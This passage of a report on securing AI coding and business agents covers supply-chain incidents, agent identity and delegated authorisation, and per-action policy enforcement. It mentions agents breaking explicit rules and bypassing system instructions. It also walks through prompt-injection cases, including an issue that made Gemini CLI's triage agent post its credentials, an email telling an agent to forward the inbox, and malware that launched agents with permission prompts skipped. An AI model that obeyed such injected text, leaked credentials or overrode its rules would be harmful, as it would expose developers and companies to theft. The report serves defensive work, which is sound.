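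Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines, because the malware lacked the permissions to turn that service on. The attacker could log in to a Mac that already allowed remote login, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Removing the extension didn't remove the malware, because the scripts it had installed kept running.

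Weeks later, Cursor traced the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored session traces, which record what agents read and did for their users. Some of the traces contained working credentials. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, then used a credential stolen from an internal system to write to the storage that served the marketplace (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

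By Cursor's count, less than 0.01% of customers had credentials in the traces. An agent that reads a key while doing its job properly may still leave a copy in the vendor's records, where the developer can't delete it and may not know it exists. Cursor has since replaced its credentials, rebuilt the marketplace and stopped sending model traffic through Fireworks.

Phorion, the security firm that analysed the malware, said it found the bad version on Open VSX, a separate marketplace that several editors use. A researcher at another firm disputed this, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which covers Cursor's later incident report, also says Open VSX was not compromised. Either way, checking the publisher's name would not have protected Cursor's users, because the attacker had replaced the files behind a genuine listing.

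MCP servers are also tools of this kind, and often get less attention. A developer published a package, postmark-mcp, that let agents send email through the service Postmark. The security company Koi found that it copied the code of Postmark's official server and worked properly for 15 versions. The sixteenth, released on 17 September 2025, secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

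Asking the user to approve each email would not have exposed the theft, because the agent's tool call was what the user wanted and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. A company could have caught the change by reviewing each update before installing it, but only if it knew it was using the server. Koi's co-founder says in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that such servers have the assistant's privileges but don't appear in any inventory of the company's software.

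### Malware that used the agents already installed

In August 2025, attackers tried to turn developers' own agents against them by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. The versions stayed on npm for four hours. Strumpflohner explains for the Nx team in *S1ngularity* that the malware searched each machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. Nx has about 6 million installs a week, so four hours at an even rate would account for about 140,000, though many of those would have been of older, clean versions.

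An agent is useful to a thief because it can pick out files that look valuable, whereas a script's author has to specify in advance what to look for. According to BeyondMachines, the malware started the agents with options that skip permission prompts. Any program running under the developer's account can do this. A permission prompt that the user can switch off may protect against the agent's mistakes, but it does little against malware with the same rights as the user.

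No agent was involved in the original break-in. Nx had an automated job that checked pull request titles, and a flaw in it let an outsider run commands by putting them in a title. The job's token could also change the repository, because Nx still had an old GitHub default that allowed this. The attackers used this access to run the publishing job with their own code and steal its npm token. Nx no longer uses stored npm tokens, and a person now has to approve each release with a second proof of identity.

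### When the agent runs in the pipeline

A developer working beside an agent might notice it reading the wrong files, but when an agent runs in a pipeline, people usually see only the result. An event such as a stranger opening an issue starts the agent. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so the team has to grant permissions in advance. The pipeline may also hold the credentials used to publish releases.

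A hosted workspace, where the agent works on a rented cloud machine, can be safer than a laptop because it doesn't have to contain the developer's personal files and saved logins. It loses that advantage if the company copies the same keys into it. The developer may also not look at the work until the pull request is ready, after the agent has run all its commands.

Aikido Security named the pipeline version of the problem PromptPwnd. The company's *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes automated jobs that put text from issues or pull requests straight into an agent's prompt and give the agent powerful tokens. BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025) covered the research on 6 December. At least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable jobs.

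One such flaw was in Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted incoming issues. The agent could run only a few commands, mainly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but these were enough to expose its credentials. In a test on a private copy of the repository, Aikido hid instructions in an issue that made the agent write its credentials into the issue's text, which anyone could have read on the real project. Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido sells software that finds such flaws. Its research shows that the attack works, but it used only test credentials and did not show that criminals had used the attack.

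By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub pipelines don't run for people without write access to the repository, but a team can turn this protection off. Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, did so on 21 December 2025, when it set up Claude to answer new issues from any GitHub user and gave it shell access. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of what followed, calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

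The job that ran Claude could not change the code and had no publishing credentials. But it shared a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who took over the first job could leave files in the cache for the second to run, and the second had publishing credentials. These could also be used to publish ordinary releases, because the registries didn't distinguish between test versions and final ones. Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the flaw could have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers.

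Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful answer. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. But when Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token. An anonymous person then told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had replaced them all.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The harm was small only because the attacker chose a harmless program. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

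Cline describes the issue-answering agent as the attacker's entry point. Khan considers it the most obvious path but found no proof that the attacker used it. Cline has withdrawn the agent, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and promised that any replacement will not have shell access.

### Which protections still work?

Software teams already have ways to stop one bad change from reaching customers. The table shows whether three of them, if fully enforced, would probably have stopped the malicious releases, based on what the companies have disclosed.

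| Protection | Amazon Q | Nx | Cline | Cursor marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch protection with required review | Probably | No | No | No |
| Checking a signed build record before installation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic had signed the extension |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Only with manual approval | Yes | Unclear |

Branch protection is a setting that rejects changes to the main branch unless they meet certain conditions, such as approval by a second person. The code-hosting service enforces it, so it applies equally to changes made by agents. However, an agent that uses an administrator's login may be able to turn it off. Nx required reviews for its pull requests, but the attackers ran the publishing job from their own branch, without needing to merge anything. A team therefore also has to limit which branches the publishing job can run from.

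A signed build can include a provenance record, which identifies the source code version and pipeline run that produced a release. The Nx team recognised the malicious versions because they had no such record, but npm still installed them. The record helps only if something blocks the installation of software without it. It also doesn't show whether the code is safe. Amazon Q's malicious code went out in an official release, so that release's record would have been genuine.

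Trusted publishing replaces stored tokens with a credential that the registry issues for a single release, after checking that the request comes from the right pipeline. PyPI introduced it in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. It would have stopped the Cline release, because there would have been no old token to forget. But an attacker whose code runs inside the publishing job can still publish from there. Nx therefore added manual approval, which an agent can't give unless it can access the person's second proof of identity.

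Short-lived credentials can also be too powerful. In Google's 72-hour case, the attackers used temporary cloud credentials to create lasting administrator rights. And the registry has to identify the pipeline correctly. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that a mistake in npm's version of the system exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

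### When an agent reviews the code

Review is the protection that depends most on who does it. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the developer who gave it the task may count as the reviewer. The repository would then record both an author and a reviewer, although only one human had looked at the change. Requiring approval from someone who did not set the task restores the second opinion.

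Many teams would like another agent to do the review, because agents produce code faster than people can read it. An agent can find bugs that a tired colleague would miss. It is a weak safeguard against prompt injection, though, because it reads much the same text as the agent that wrote the code. If a hidden instruction fools the author with probability a, the chance that it also gets past the reviewer is:

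a × P(the reviewer is fooled, given that the author was)

Suppose the instruction fools each agent 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, it would fool both 0.25% of the time. If both agents run the same model and fail on the same texts, it fools both 5% of the time, and the review adds nothing. A reviewer built on a different model should do better, but Nasr and colleagues broke several kinds of defence, so a team shouldn't assume that two models fail independently.

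A reviewing agent can also be attacked. It has to read pull requests from strangers, and if its token can write to the repository, it has the same weakness as the agents in Aikido's research. Cline removed its automated pull-request reviewer along with the agent that answered issues.

A team can still use an agent as a first reviewer if it has no shell access or publishing credentials and its approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. People can then concentrate on changes that could give an attacker a lasting foothold, such as pipeline edits, new packages and changes to the agents' own instruction files. These changes may be only a line long and look like routine maintenance.

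## How should an agent be identified and given authority?

The token the agent found at PocketOS came from Jer Crane's Railway account. The token didn't record that an agent was using it or what the agent's task was, so Railway had no reason to refuse the deletion. If agents had their own identities, the system receiving a request could check which agent sent it, for whom, and how much authority the agent had for the job.

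### What companies do now

Many companies still let agents use shared accounts or a person's identity. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. According to its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), agents used shared service accounts in 43% of organisations and could operate under a person's identity in 31%. About half (52%) of organisations used workload identities, which belong to a particular piece of running software. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said agents often receive more access than they need.

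Sixty-eight percent of respondents could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the wording as "very clearly", so this figure may include people who can usually tell them apart.

The Alliance also claims that most agents borrow identities, but it surveyed organisations rather than agents. A company where one agent uses a shared account and 99 have their own identities would count as much towards the 43% as a company where all 100 use a shared account. The three shares add up to 126%, so many organisations evidently do more than one of these things.

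Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, though the Alliance's staff analysed the answers. An identity vendor also sponsored another Alliance survey, in which 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The 68% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, which people who answer an online survey about agents are not.

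Such a survey can show that borrowed identities are common among the companies that answered, but not how often they lead to harm. Cloud Security Alliance reports that 81% think manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials, which is a measure of opinion. The admissions of ignorance are more convincing, because respondents had little reason to invent them. A third did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) emphasises that ownership was also scattered. Only 9% named the identity team as the main owner of agents' access.

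### Acting for a user, or on its own account

An agent may act for a user, as when a clerk asks it to check an invoice, or on its own behalf, as when it ranks overdue customer accounts every night without anyone asking.

When an agent acts for a user, the log has to name both. If it names only the user, an investigator can't tell whether the user made the request, the agent made it for the user, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out. Without the user's name, nobody can check whether that person was entitled to make the request. An agent acting on its own has no user to name, so its record should lead to a person who answers for it. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, calls this person a named sponsor.

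Companies also need to keep the two modes apart. Suppose the invoice agent has its own authority to release small recurring payments overnight. During the day, a clerk without payment rights asks it to release one. If the agent's software falls back on the overnight credential, the clerk has turned the agent into a confused deputy. The software should choose the credential according to who started the task, and the model should not be able to influence that choice.

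### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorisation, has an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693). An agent's software can use it to swap a user's token for a narrower one that also names the agent. For the invoice agent, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The clerk signs in. The company's authorisation server, the software that issues its tokens, gives the host application a token that identifies the clerk.
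2. The agent's software proves its own identity to the same server and receives a token of its own.
3. When the agent needs the ERP system, its software sends the server both tokens. The clerk's is the subject token, because the agent will act on the clerk's behalf, and the agent's is the actor token. The request also names the audience, meaning the system that will receive the new token, and the scope the software wants.
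4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that this agent may act for this clerk. It then decides how much scope to grant, which may be less than the software requested.
5. The server issues a new token that expires after a few minutes.
6. The agent's software sends the new token with each tool call. The ERP system checks the audience, scope and expiry, applies the clerk's own limits, and logs both names.

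A simplified version of the new token would contain:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk-417",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "erp-system",
  "scope": "orders:read deliveries:read invoices:read",
  "exp": "10:05"
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, "act" the actor, "aud" the audience and "exp" the expiry time. A real token also carries the server's digital signature, so the agent can't add a permission without making the token invalid. If someone steals this token, it won't work in the payroll application, and it will stop working in the ERP system at 10:05.

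The standard makes the actor token optional. Without it, the server can issue a token that names only the clerk, and the ERP system again can't distinguish the clerk from the agent. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have the problem that 68% of the survey's respondents reported.

### The intersection rule

The standard leaves it to the authorisation server to decide how much scope to grant in step 4. A sound rule is that the agent may do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow. If U, A and T are these three sets of permissions, the agent's authority is their intersection:

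U ∩ A ∩ T

For payments, this means the lowest limit applies. For example, a finance manager might be able to release payments of up to 50,000, a junior clerk up to 5,000, and the invoice agent up to 10,000.

| Request | User's limit | Agent's limit | Task's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager asks the agent to check an invoice | 50,000 | 10,000 | Read only | The agent can't release any payment |
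| Manager asks it to pay an invoice for 7,200 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 7,200 | Allowed |
| Manager asks it to pay an invoice for 30,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | Refused, because the agent's limit is 10,000 |
| Junior clerk asks it to pay the invoice for 7,200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 7,200 | Refused, because the clerk's limit is 5,000 |

The user's limit prevents the confused deputy problem, because the clerk gains nothing by going through the agent. The agent's limit reduces the damage if an attacker hijacks an agent working for a powerful user. In the first row, the task's limit protects the company even if the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay it.

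The task's limit is the hardest of the three to set. If the model chooses the scope after reading the invoice, an attacker who has hijacked the model can ask for more access. The limit therefore has to come from outside the model, perhaps from the button the manager clicked or a fixed workflow. This suits a narrow job like checking an invoice, but the company has little basis for choosing permissions in advance for a broader request, such as finding out why a supplier is unhappy.

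The rule can also be too strict. An employee who isn't allowed to open the finance director's calendar may still reasonably need to know when the director is free, and under the rule a calendar bot couldn't help. The company could solve this with a tool that everyone may use and that returns only free times, which would be much safer than giving the bot access to every calendar.

An ordinary scope such as "payments:release" can't specify an amount. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions. With it, a token could include the 7,200 limit. Otherwise the ERP system has to store both the user's and the agent's limits and apply the lower one.

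### When agents delegate to other agents

If the invoice agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the authority should only shrink. Where P₁ is the first agent's authority, the second agent's is:

P₂ = P₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂

Suppose the manager asks the invoice agent to release a batch of approved invoices and, in doing so, authorizes it to make payments of up to 10,000. The invoice agent passes the work to a payment agent whose own limit is 25,000. The payment agent can still release only up to 10,000, because the invoice agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If the payment agent then asks a third agent to look up an exchange rate, the third agent gets permission to read the rate but not to make payments.

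The same rule would expose the orchestrator that had no role in the ERP system but directed three agents that did. The orchestrator would have no authority to pass on, so the agents could do nothing on its behalf. To make the arrangement work, the company would have to give the orchestrator all three permissions openly, and an ordinary segregation-of-duties check would then find the conflict. This protection fails if the payment agent carries out the orchestrator's instruction under its own authority.

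Token exchange can record the chain of agents by nesting the earlier ones inside the actor field. But under the standard, the nested names are only informational, and the receiving system must base its decision on the user and the current agent. The server therefore has to narrow the authority each time it issues a token, though the standard doesn't require this. According to WorkOS, which sells login and access software, the problems start with chains of three or more agents.

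The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is working on drafts that could help. Under the Transaction Tokens draft, tokens would carry details of what the user authorised through a whole chain of calls, so that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. NIST mentions two other drafts, which build on OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for software identity. One covers workload identity across several systems, and the other covers carrying a user's sign-in from one application to another. A company that builds on these drafts now may have to rework its systems when the drafts change.

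### Proving which agent is calling

In step 2 of the exchange, the agent's software had to prove its identity. If it uses a password stored in a file, a thief can copy the file and impersonate the agent. SPIFFE avoids this by giving identities to running software. An associated program, SPIRE, compares features of the software, such as the machine it runs on and the image it started from, with a register. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. An invoice agent and a coding agent on the same servers would get different identities.

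Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, proposed in its comments to NIST assigning an agent's identity and permissions to the environment it runs in. This suits agents on company servers better than those on developers' laptops, where agents often work under the developer's own login. NIST warns that local agents also make it hard to keep a central register.

Even a reliable check identifies only the software. An invoice agent following an attacker's instructions would still get its certificate, because the attacker changed the text the model read, not the program.

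Companies also have to keep the register up to date. They already use a standard called SCIM to create, update and remove accounts across many applications, and Booth and colleagues suggest it could do the same for agents. When a project ends, one request could then remove the agent's accounts from the ERP system, the code repository and the cloud. But this only works if someone knows the agent exists, and another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. It also found gaps in how companies retire agents.

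Removing the account may not stop the agent immediately, because many systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether its holder still has an account. This is another reason to make tokens last minutes instead of months. Shutting down one machine may not be enough either, because a compromised agent can reach several connected services, as participants in a NIST workshop noted (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

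### Old keys and old applications

A single forgotten key can undo all of this. As NIST notes, companies often leave static API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If K is everything that such a key allows, an agent that finds it and can use it has the reachable access:

(U ∩ A ∩ T) ∪ K

Narrowing the reporting agent's own token, for example, would not have blocked any of the five ERP operations that the token in the shared folder allowed. The company has to find and cancel that old token, then check that it cancelled the right one, which Cline failed to do with its npm token.

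Another OAuth extension, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to a private key. The sender has to use the key with every request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use the token. This doesn't help against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent's software can still use the key.

Some older applications accept only a username and a password. A company can put a gateway in front of such an application that checks the new tokens and then logs in with an old service account. The application's log then names only the service account. The gateway therefore has to apply the user's limits and record who asked for what. Anyone who gets the service account's password can bypass both.

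### NIST's identity project

NIST's cybersecurity centre wants to find out how far existing standards can handle identifying agents and giving them authority. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, was open for comment until April 2026. Besides the question about least privilege, the centre asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action.

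It also raised the question of what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. A manager might be allowed to see travel bookings, meeting schedules and legal invoices, but an agent that combined them could reveal a planned takeover that the manager isn't supposed to know about. Each step would satisfy the intersection rule, because the rule checks each source separately.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 responses. NIST has since published a summary of them on an online hub, according to the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI). The August post, which also drew on the responses, warned companies about agents that share people's credentials, carry long-lived keys, have broad access or run under local user accounts.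 In September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration for agents that help develop and release software.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. Under these, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. An agent's permissions are also kept separate from its decisions about how to do the task. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* adds that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together, and that NIST admits current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. NIST has not yet published its practical guide with tested examples, so the principles remain advice that nobody has shown to work as a whole.

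### Products and alliances

Companies can already buy some of this. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the service that many organisations use to manage employees' logins. It is built around blueprints, which Microsoft describes as templates for creating agent identities and containers for managing them. A company could use one blueprint for all its invoice agents, so administrators don't have to set up each one from scratch.

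Microsoft modelled the product closely on its older system for registering applications. In that system, attackers have long tricked people into approving malicious applications, which then have genuine access to company data. The security company Proofpoint found that agent identities can be abused in many of the same ways. Its *BluePhishing* (2026) describes how an attacker can get into an organisation when someone consents to a third party's blueprint. An agent that gets in this way has a proper identity of its own, so companies need to restrict who may approve outside agents as carefully as they restrict what the agents can do.

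Twelve companies, including Okta, AWS, Google Cloud, Salesforce and ServiceNow, launched the Blueprint Alliance on 22 September 2026, hoping to get different vendors' products to work together. The alliance is unrelated to Microsoft's blueprints. Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) lists principles much like NIST's: every agent has a distinct identity, its access depends on the task, and the company can trace delegation from end to end. The members plan to share warnings through existing standards, so that if one company's monitoring detects a hijacked agent, another company's product can cut off the agent's access.

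Okta, which sells identity software, published the first version of the architecture in March. Sandeep Kumbhat, one of its technology chiefs, told SC Media that nobody else was taking the initiative. That claim is hard to accept because NIST's project was already under way in February, and Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is dated 20 March. SC Media's *Okta* also questions how a member that sells data security, for instance, could apply the identity principles. The members have promised to publish their joint test results, which will be better evidence than the list of principles. Microsoft and SAP are not among the founding members, so a company that runs its finances on SAP and its logins on Microsoft can't assume the results will apply to it.

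### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Some specialists think agents need a new kind of identity, and others think companies should just manage service accounts properly. Bradshaw argues for a new kind of identity, using a hypothetical purchasing agent that reuses an old service account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details. He blames these problems on the lack of a sponsor, undivided permissions, long-lived credentials, poor records, and a failure to declare or enforce how independently the agent could act.

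Most of these are familiar failures in managing service accounts, and a company could fix them with existing methods. Deciding how far the agent may go before it has to ask someone is a newer problem, because an ordinary script doesn't choose how far to go.

NIST was closer to the second view in its August post, arguing that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades and that existing standards are the right foundation. Commenters responding to a separate NIST request in early 2026 took a middle position. According to Technology Policy Institute (2026), they broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) cautioned that people and agents expect more precise control than today's identity systems can provide.

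Several commenters on the August post were promoting their own products. One of them, Hushmesh, argued that agents need a new cryptographic foundation. Its reasoning is that anyone who accepts an agent's identity also has to trust the administrators, keys and infrastructure of the organisation that runs it, so when agents from several organisations work together, everyone has to trust all of those organisations.

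This argument is strongest for agents that belong to another company. NIST's project leaves those agents out of its first phase. If a carrier's agent contacts a manufacturer's purchasing agent, the manufacturer can't inspect the carrier's agent's software or check who gave that agent its task. Inside one company, a separate account, a named owner, short-lived tokens and a log with both names would cover most of what either side wants, and existing standards can provide them.

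Companies should review the access of an agent's service account when they upgrade the agent's model, much as they would review an employee's access after a job change. Companies often keep an account's permissions when they update the program that uses it, but a more capable model can reach more with the same permissions, as AISI's tests showed. The Blueprint Alliance's architecture includes model versions in its access reviews for this reason.

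### A permitted payment can still be wrong

Suppose an attacker poses as a supplier and persuades the accounts department to change the supplier's bank details. The real supplier then sends an invoice for 7,200, and the finance manager asks the agent to pay it. The money goes to the attacker, even though the token is genuine, the ERP system logs both names correctly, and the amount is within the limits for the manager, the agent and the task.

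One reader commented under NIST's post that permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. A more detailed token could specify the bank account as well as the amount, but that would help only if someone had first checked the account against a source that the attacker couldn't change.

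## How can each action be checked before it takes effect?

A token sets limits on what an agent may do before the agent starts work. A company can also check each tool call as the agent makes it, when the supplier, the amount and the bank account are known. For instance, software could compare the bank account on a payment with the one in the supplier's record and refuse the payment if they differ.

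### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write a limit such as "never pay more than 5,000" into its prompt. The model usually complies, but if it proposes a payment of 9,000 anyway, the instruction can't block it. PocketOS's agent broke explicit rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

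Taking away the tools an agent doesn't need can greatly reduce successful attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several defences on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, using the 2024 model GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time with special markers around untrusted text, and 25.4% of the time when the user's request was repeated. Removing the tools that a task didn't need lowered the success rate to 6.5%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. A model chose which tools to remove before the agent read anything an attacker could have written, so injected text couldn't bring a tool back.

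Enforcement needs two components outside the model. A policy decision point decides whether to allow an action, and a policy enforcement point lets the action through or blocks it. Both can be part of a gateway between the agent and its tools, where SAP's MCP Gateway sits. The agencies recommend central policy decision points for each action.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 318 from Harlow Paper, an invented supplier.

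1. The model proposes a tool call that would release 4,200 to a bank account.
2. The call goes to the gateway, which acts as the enforcement point. The gateway checks the agent's token and adds facts that the model can't change, such as the manager's identity and the time.
3. The gateway sends the whole request to the policy decision point.
4. The decision point looks up the invoice and the supplier's account, applies its rules and answers "allow" or "refuse". If no rule matches, it refuses.
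5. After an "allow", the gateway calls the ERP system with a credential that the agent never sees. The ERP system runs its own permission check and releases the payment.
6. After a "refuse", the gateway returns an error to the model, which can correct the request or report the problem to the manager.

Step 4 blocks any call that no rule allows, because nobody can list every harmful call in advance. If the ERP vendor adds a refund tool, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule that allows it. If calls were allowed by default, the agent could issue refunds as soon as the tool was added.

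The request also has to stay the same between approval and payment, or a hijacked agent could get approval for one account and send the money to another. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this with a code computed from a secret key and every detail of the request. A separate program, the only one that can carry out the action, recomputes the code and refuses the request if the code differs or if the approval is too old or already used. In 29 tests, it refused all 25 altered or forged requests and accepted the four legitimate ones. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds, compared with 500 to 2,000 for a typical model response, so a company has little reason to skip it for speed.

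### A payment policy and a running total

A simple policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
allow read_order, read_delivery, read_invoice

allow release_payment if
    the user may release payments
    and amount <= 5,000
    and amount <= the unpaid balance of the invoice
    and account = the account in the supplier record

forbid release_payment if
    the supplier's account changed in the last 14 days

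refuse everything else
```

A "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule. The condition on the account stops a false invoice from redirecting a payment. The "forbid" rule protects against an attacker who has already persuaded the accounts department to change the supplier's record, because it gives the company two weeks to phone the supplier.

However, the 5,000 limit applies to each payment separately. An attacker who controls the agent and has placed enough false invoices in the system could have it release 40 payments of 4,900. Each one is within the limit, but together they come to:

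40 × 4,900 = 196,000

To prevent this, the decision point has to keep a running total and apply one more condition:

```
paid_today + amount <= 20,000
```

The first four payments bring the total to 19,600. The fifth would bring it to 24,500, so the decision point refuses it and every later payment of that size until the next day.

The total has to be stored where the agent can't reset it, and the decision point has to check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, if the total is 14,700 and two requests for 4,900 arrive together, each may appear to fit within the limit, and the company would pay out 24,500. The company also has to decide which agents' payments count toward the total. If ten agents each had their own total, an attacker who controlled all ten could still take 196,000 in a day. An attacker could take the same amount through one agent in ten days, so the company may also want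 a monthly limit and a limit for each supplier.

### Cedar policies at AWS

AWS has sold a service of this kind since March 2026 as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to an AgentCore gateway. The gateway intercepts each call between an agent and a tool and checks it against the rules.

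Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides any rule that permits a call. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a "forbid" rule with no conditions, which administrators can use to quickly stop all tool calls through the gateway during an incident.

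AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of "$500 or less". The Cedar rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This does little harm, but it shows how easily a rule can differ from the sentence it is based on. The rule also has the same weakness as the 5,000 limit, because a hundred refunds of $490 would all satisfy it. A company using it would also need a running total, perhaps in the refund system itself.

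All this comes from AWS's documentation, which explains how the service should work but isn't evidence of how well it withstands an attack.

### Which tool, which values, which source

A policy can check which tool the agent calls, what values it passes to the tool, and where those values came from. Each check catches attacks that the previous one misses.

| Check | Rule for the invoice agent | What could still go wrong |
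|---|---|---|
| Tool | It may call release_payment | It pays the attacker's account |
| Arguments | It may pay up to 5,000 to an account on an approved list | It pays the wrong supplier on the list |
| Source of the data | The account number must come from the supplier record | Someone has already falsified the record |

Checking which tool an agent calls works well when the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't. It doesn't help when the user has asked for a payment and the attacker wants a different one, because both payments use the same tool.

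*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks the arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. By then, Progent's policy allows Slack messages only to the user and no outgoing email, so it blocks the attacker's call while the agent can still post the summary.

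An approved list can also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a small 2026 test with simulated banking tasks, a list of known payees blocked a genuine payment to a new payee. This reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80%. Checking the source of an account number could be more flexible, because the check could accept a new number that the manager had typed in but refuse the same number if it came from an email.

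### How CaMeL tracks the source

The best-known system for tracking sources is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and nine other researchers proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. One plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL took this division from a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 and added a record of where each value came from and who may read it.

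If the manager asked a CaMeL agent to pay invoice 318 from Harlow Paper, the planning model might write this program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(318)
amount  = extract("amount due", invoice)
account = supplier_record("Harlow Paper").account
release_payment(account, amount)
```

The system would then work as follows:

1. The planning model writes the program using only the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the invoice, so instructions hidden there can't add a step.
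2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the invoice to the other model, called the quarantined model. This model can return an amount, but it can't call a tool or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. The tags show that the amount came from the invoice and the account number from the supplier record. They also show who may read each value.
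5. Before it releases the payment, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy. This policy accepts an account number only from the supplier record, so the payment can go ahead.

Suppose the planner had instead written a program that took the account number from the invoice. An attacker could then get the quarantined model to return the attacker's own account number. Separating the two models wouldn't prevent this, because the program would run as planned with the wrong number. But the tag would mark the number as coming from the invoice, so the interpreter would refuse the payment.

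The tags that record who may read a piece of data protect confidential data in a similar way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse to send a contract to someone who isn't one of the contract's permitted readers, even if the agent may email that person about other things.

This tracking is hard to get right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL could still leak a secret such as an account balance. Suppose a program changes a setting only when a secret condition is true. CaMeL tags the setting as secret if it changes but not if it stays the same, even though an unchanged setting reveals that the condition is false. The program can then leak that information by taking a public action that depends on the untagged setting.

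### How researchers test these systems

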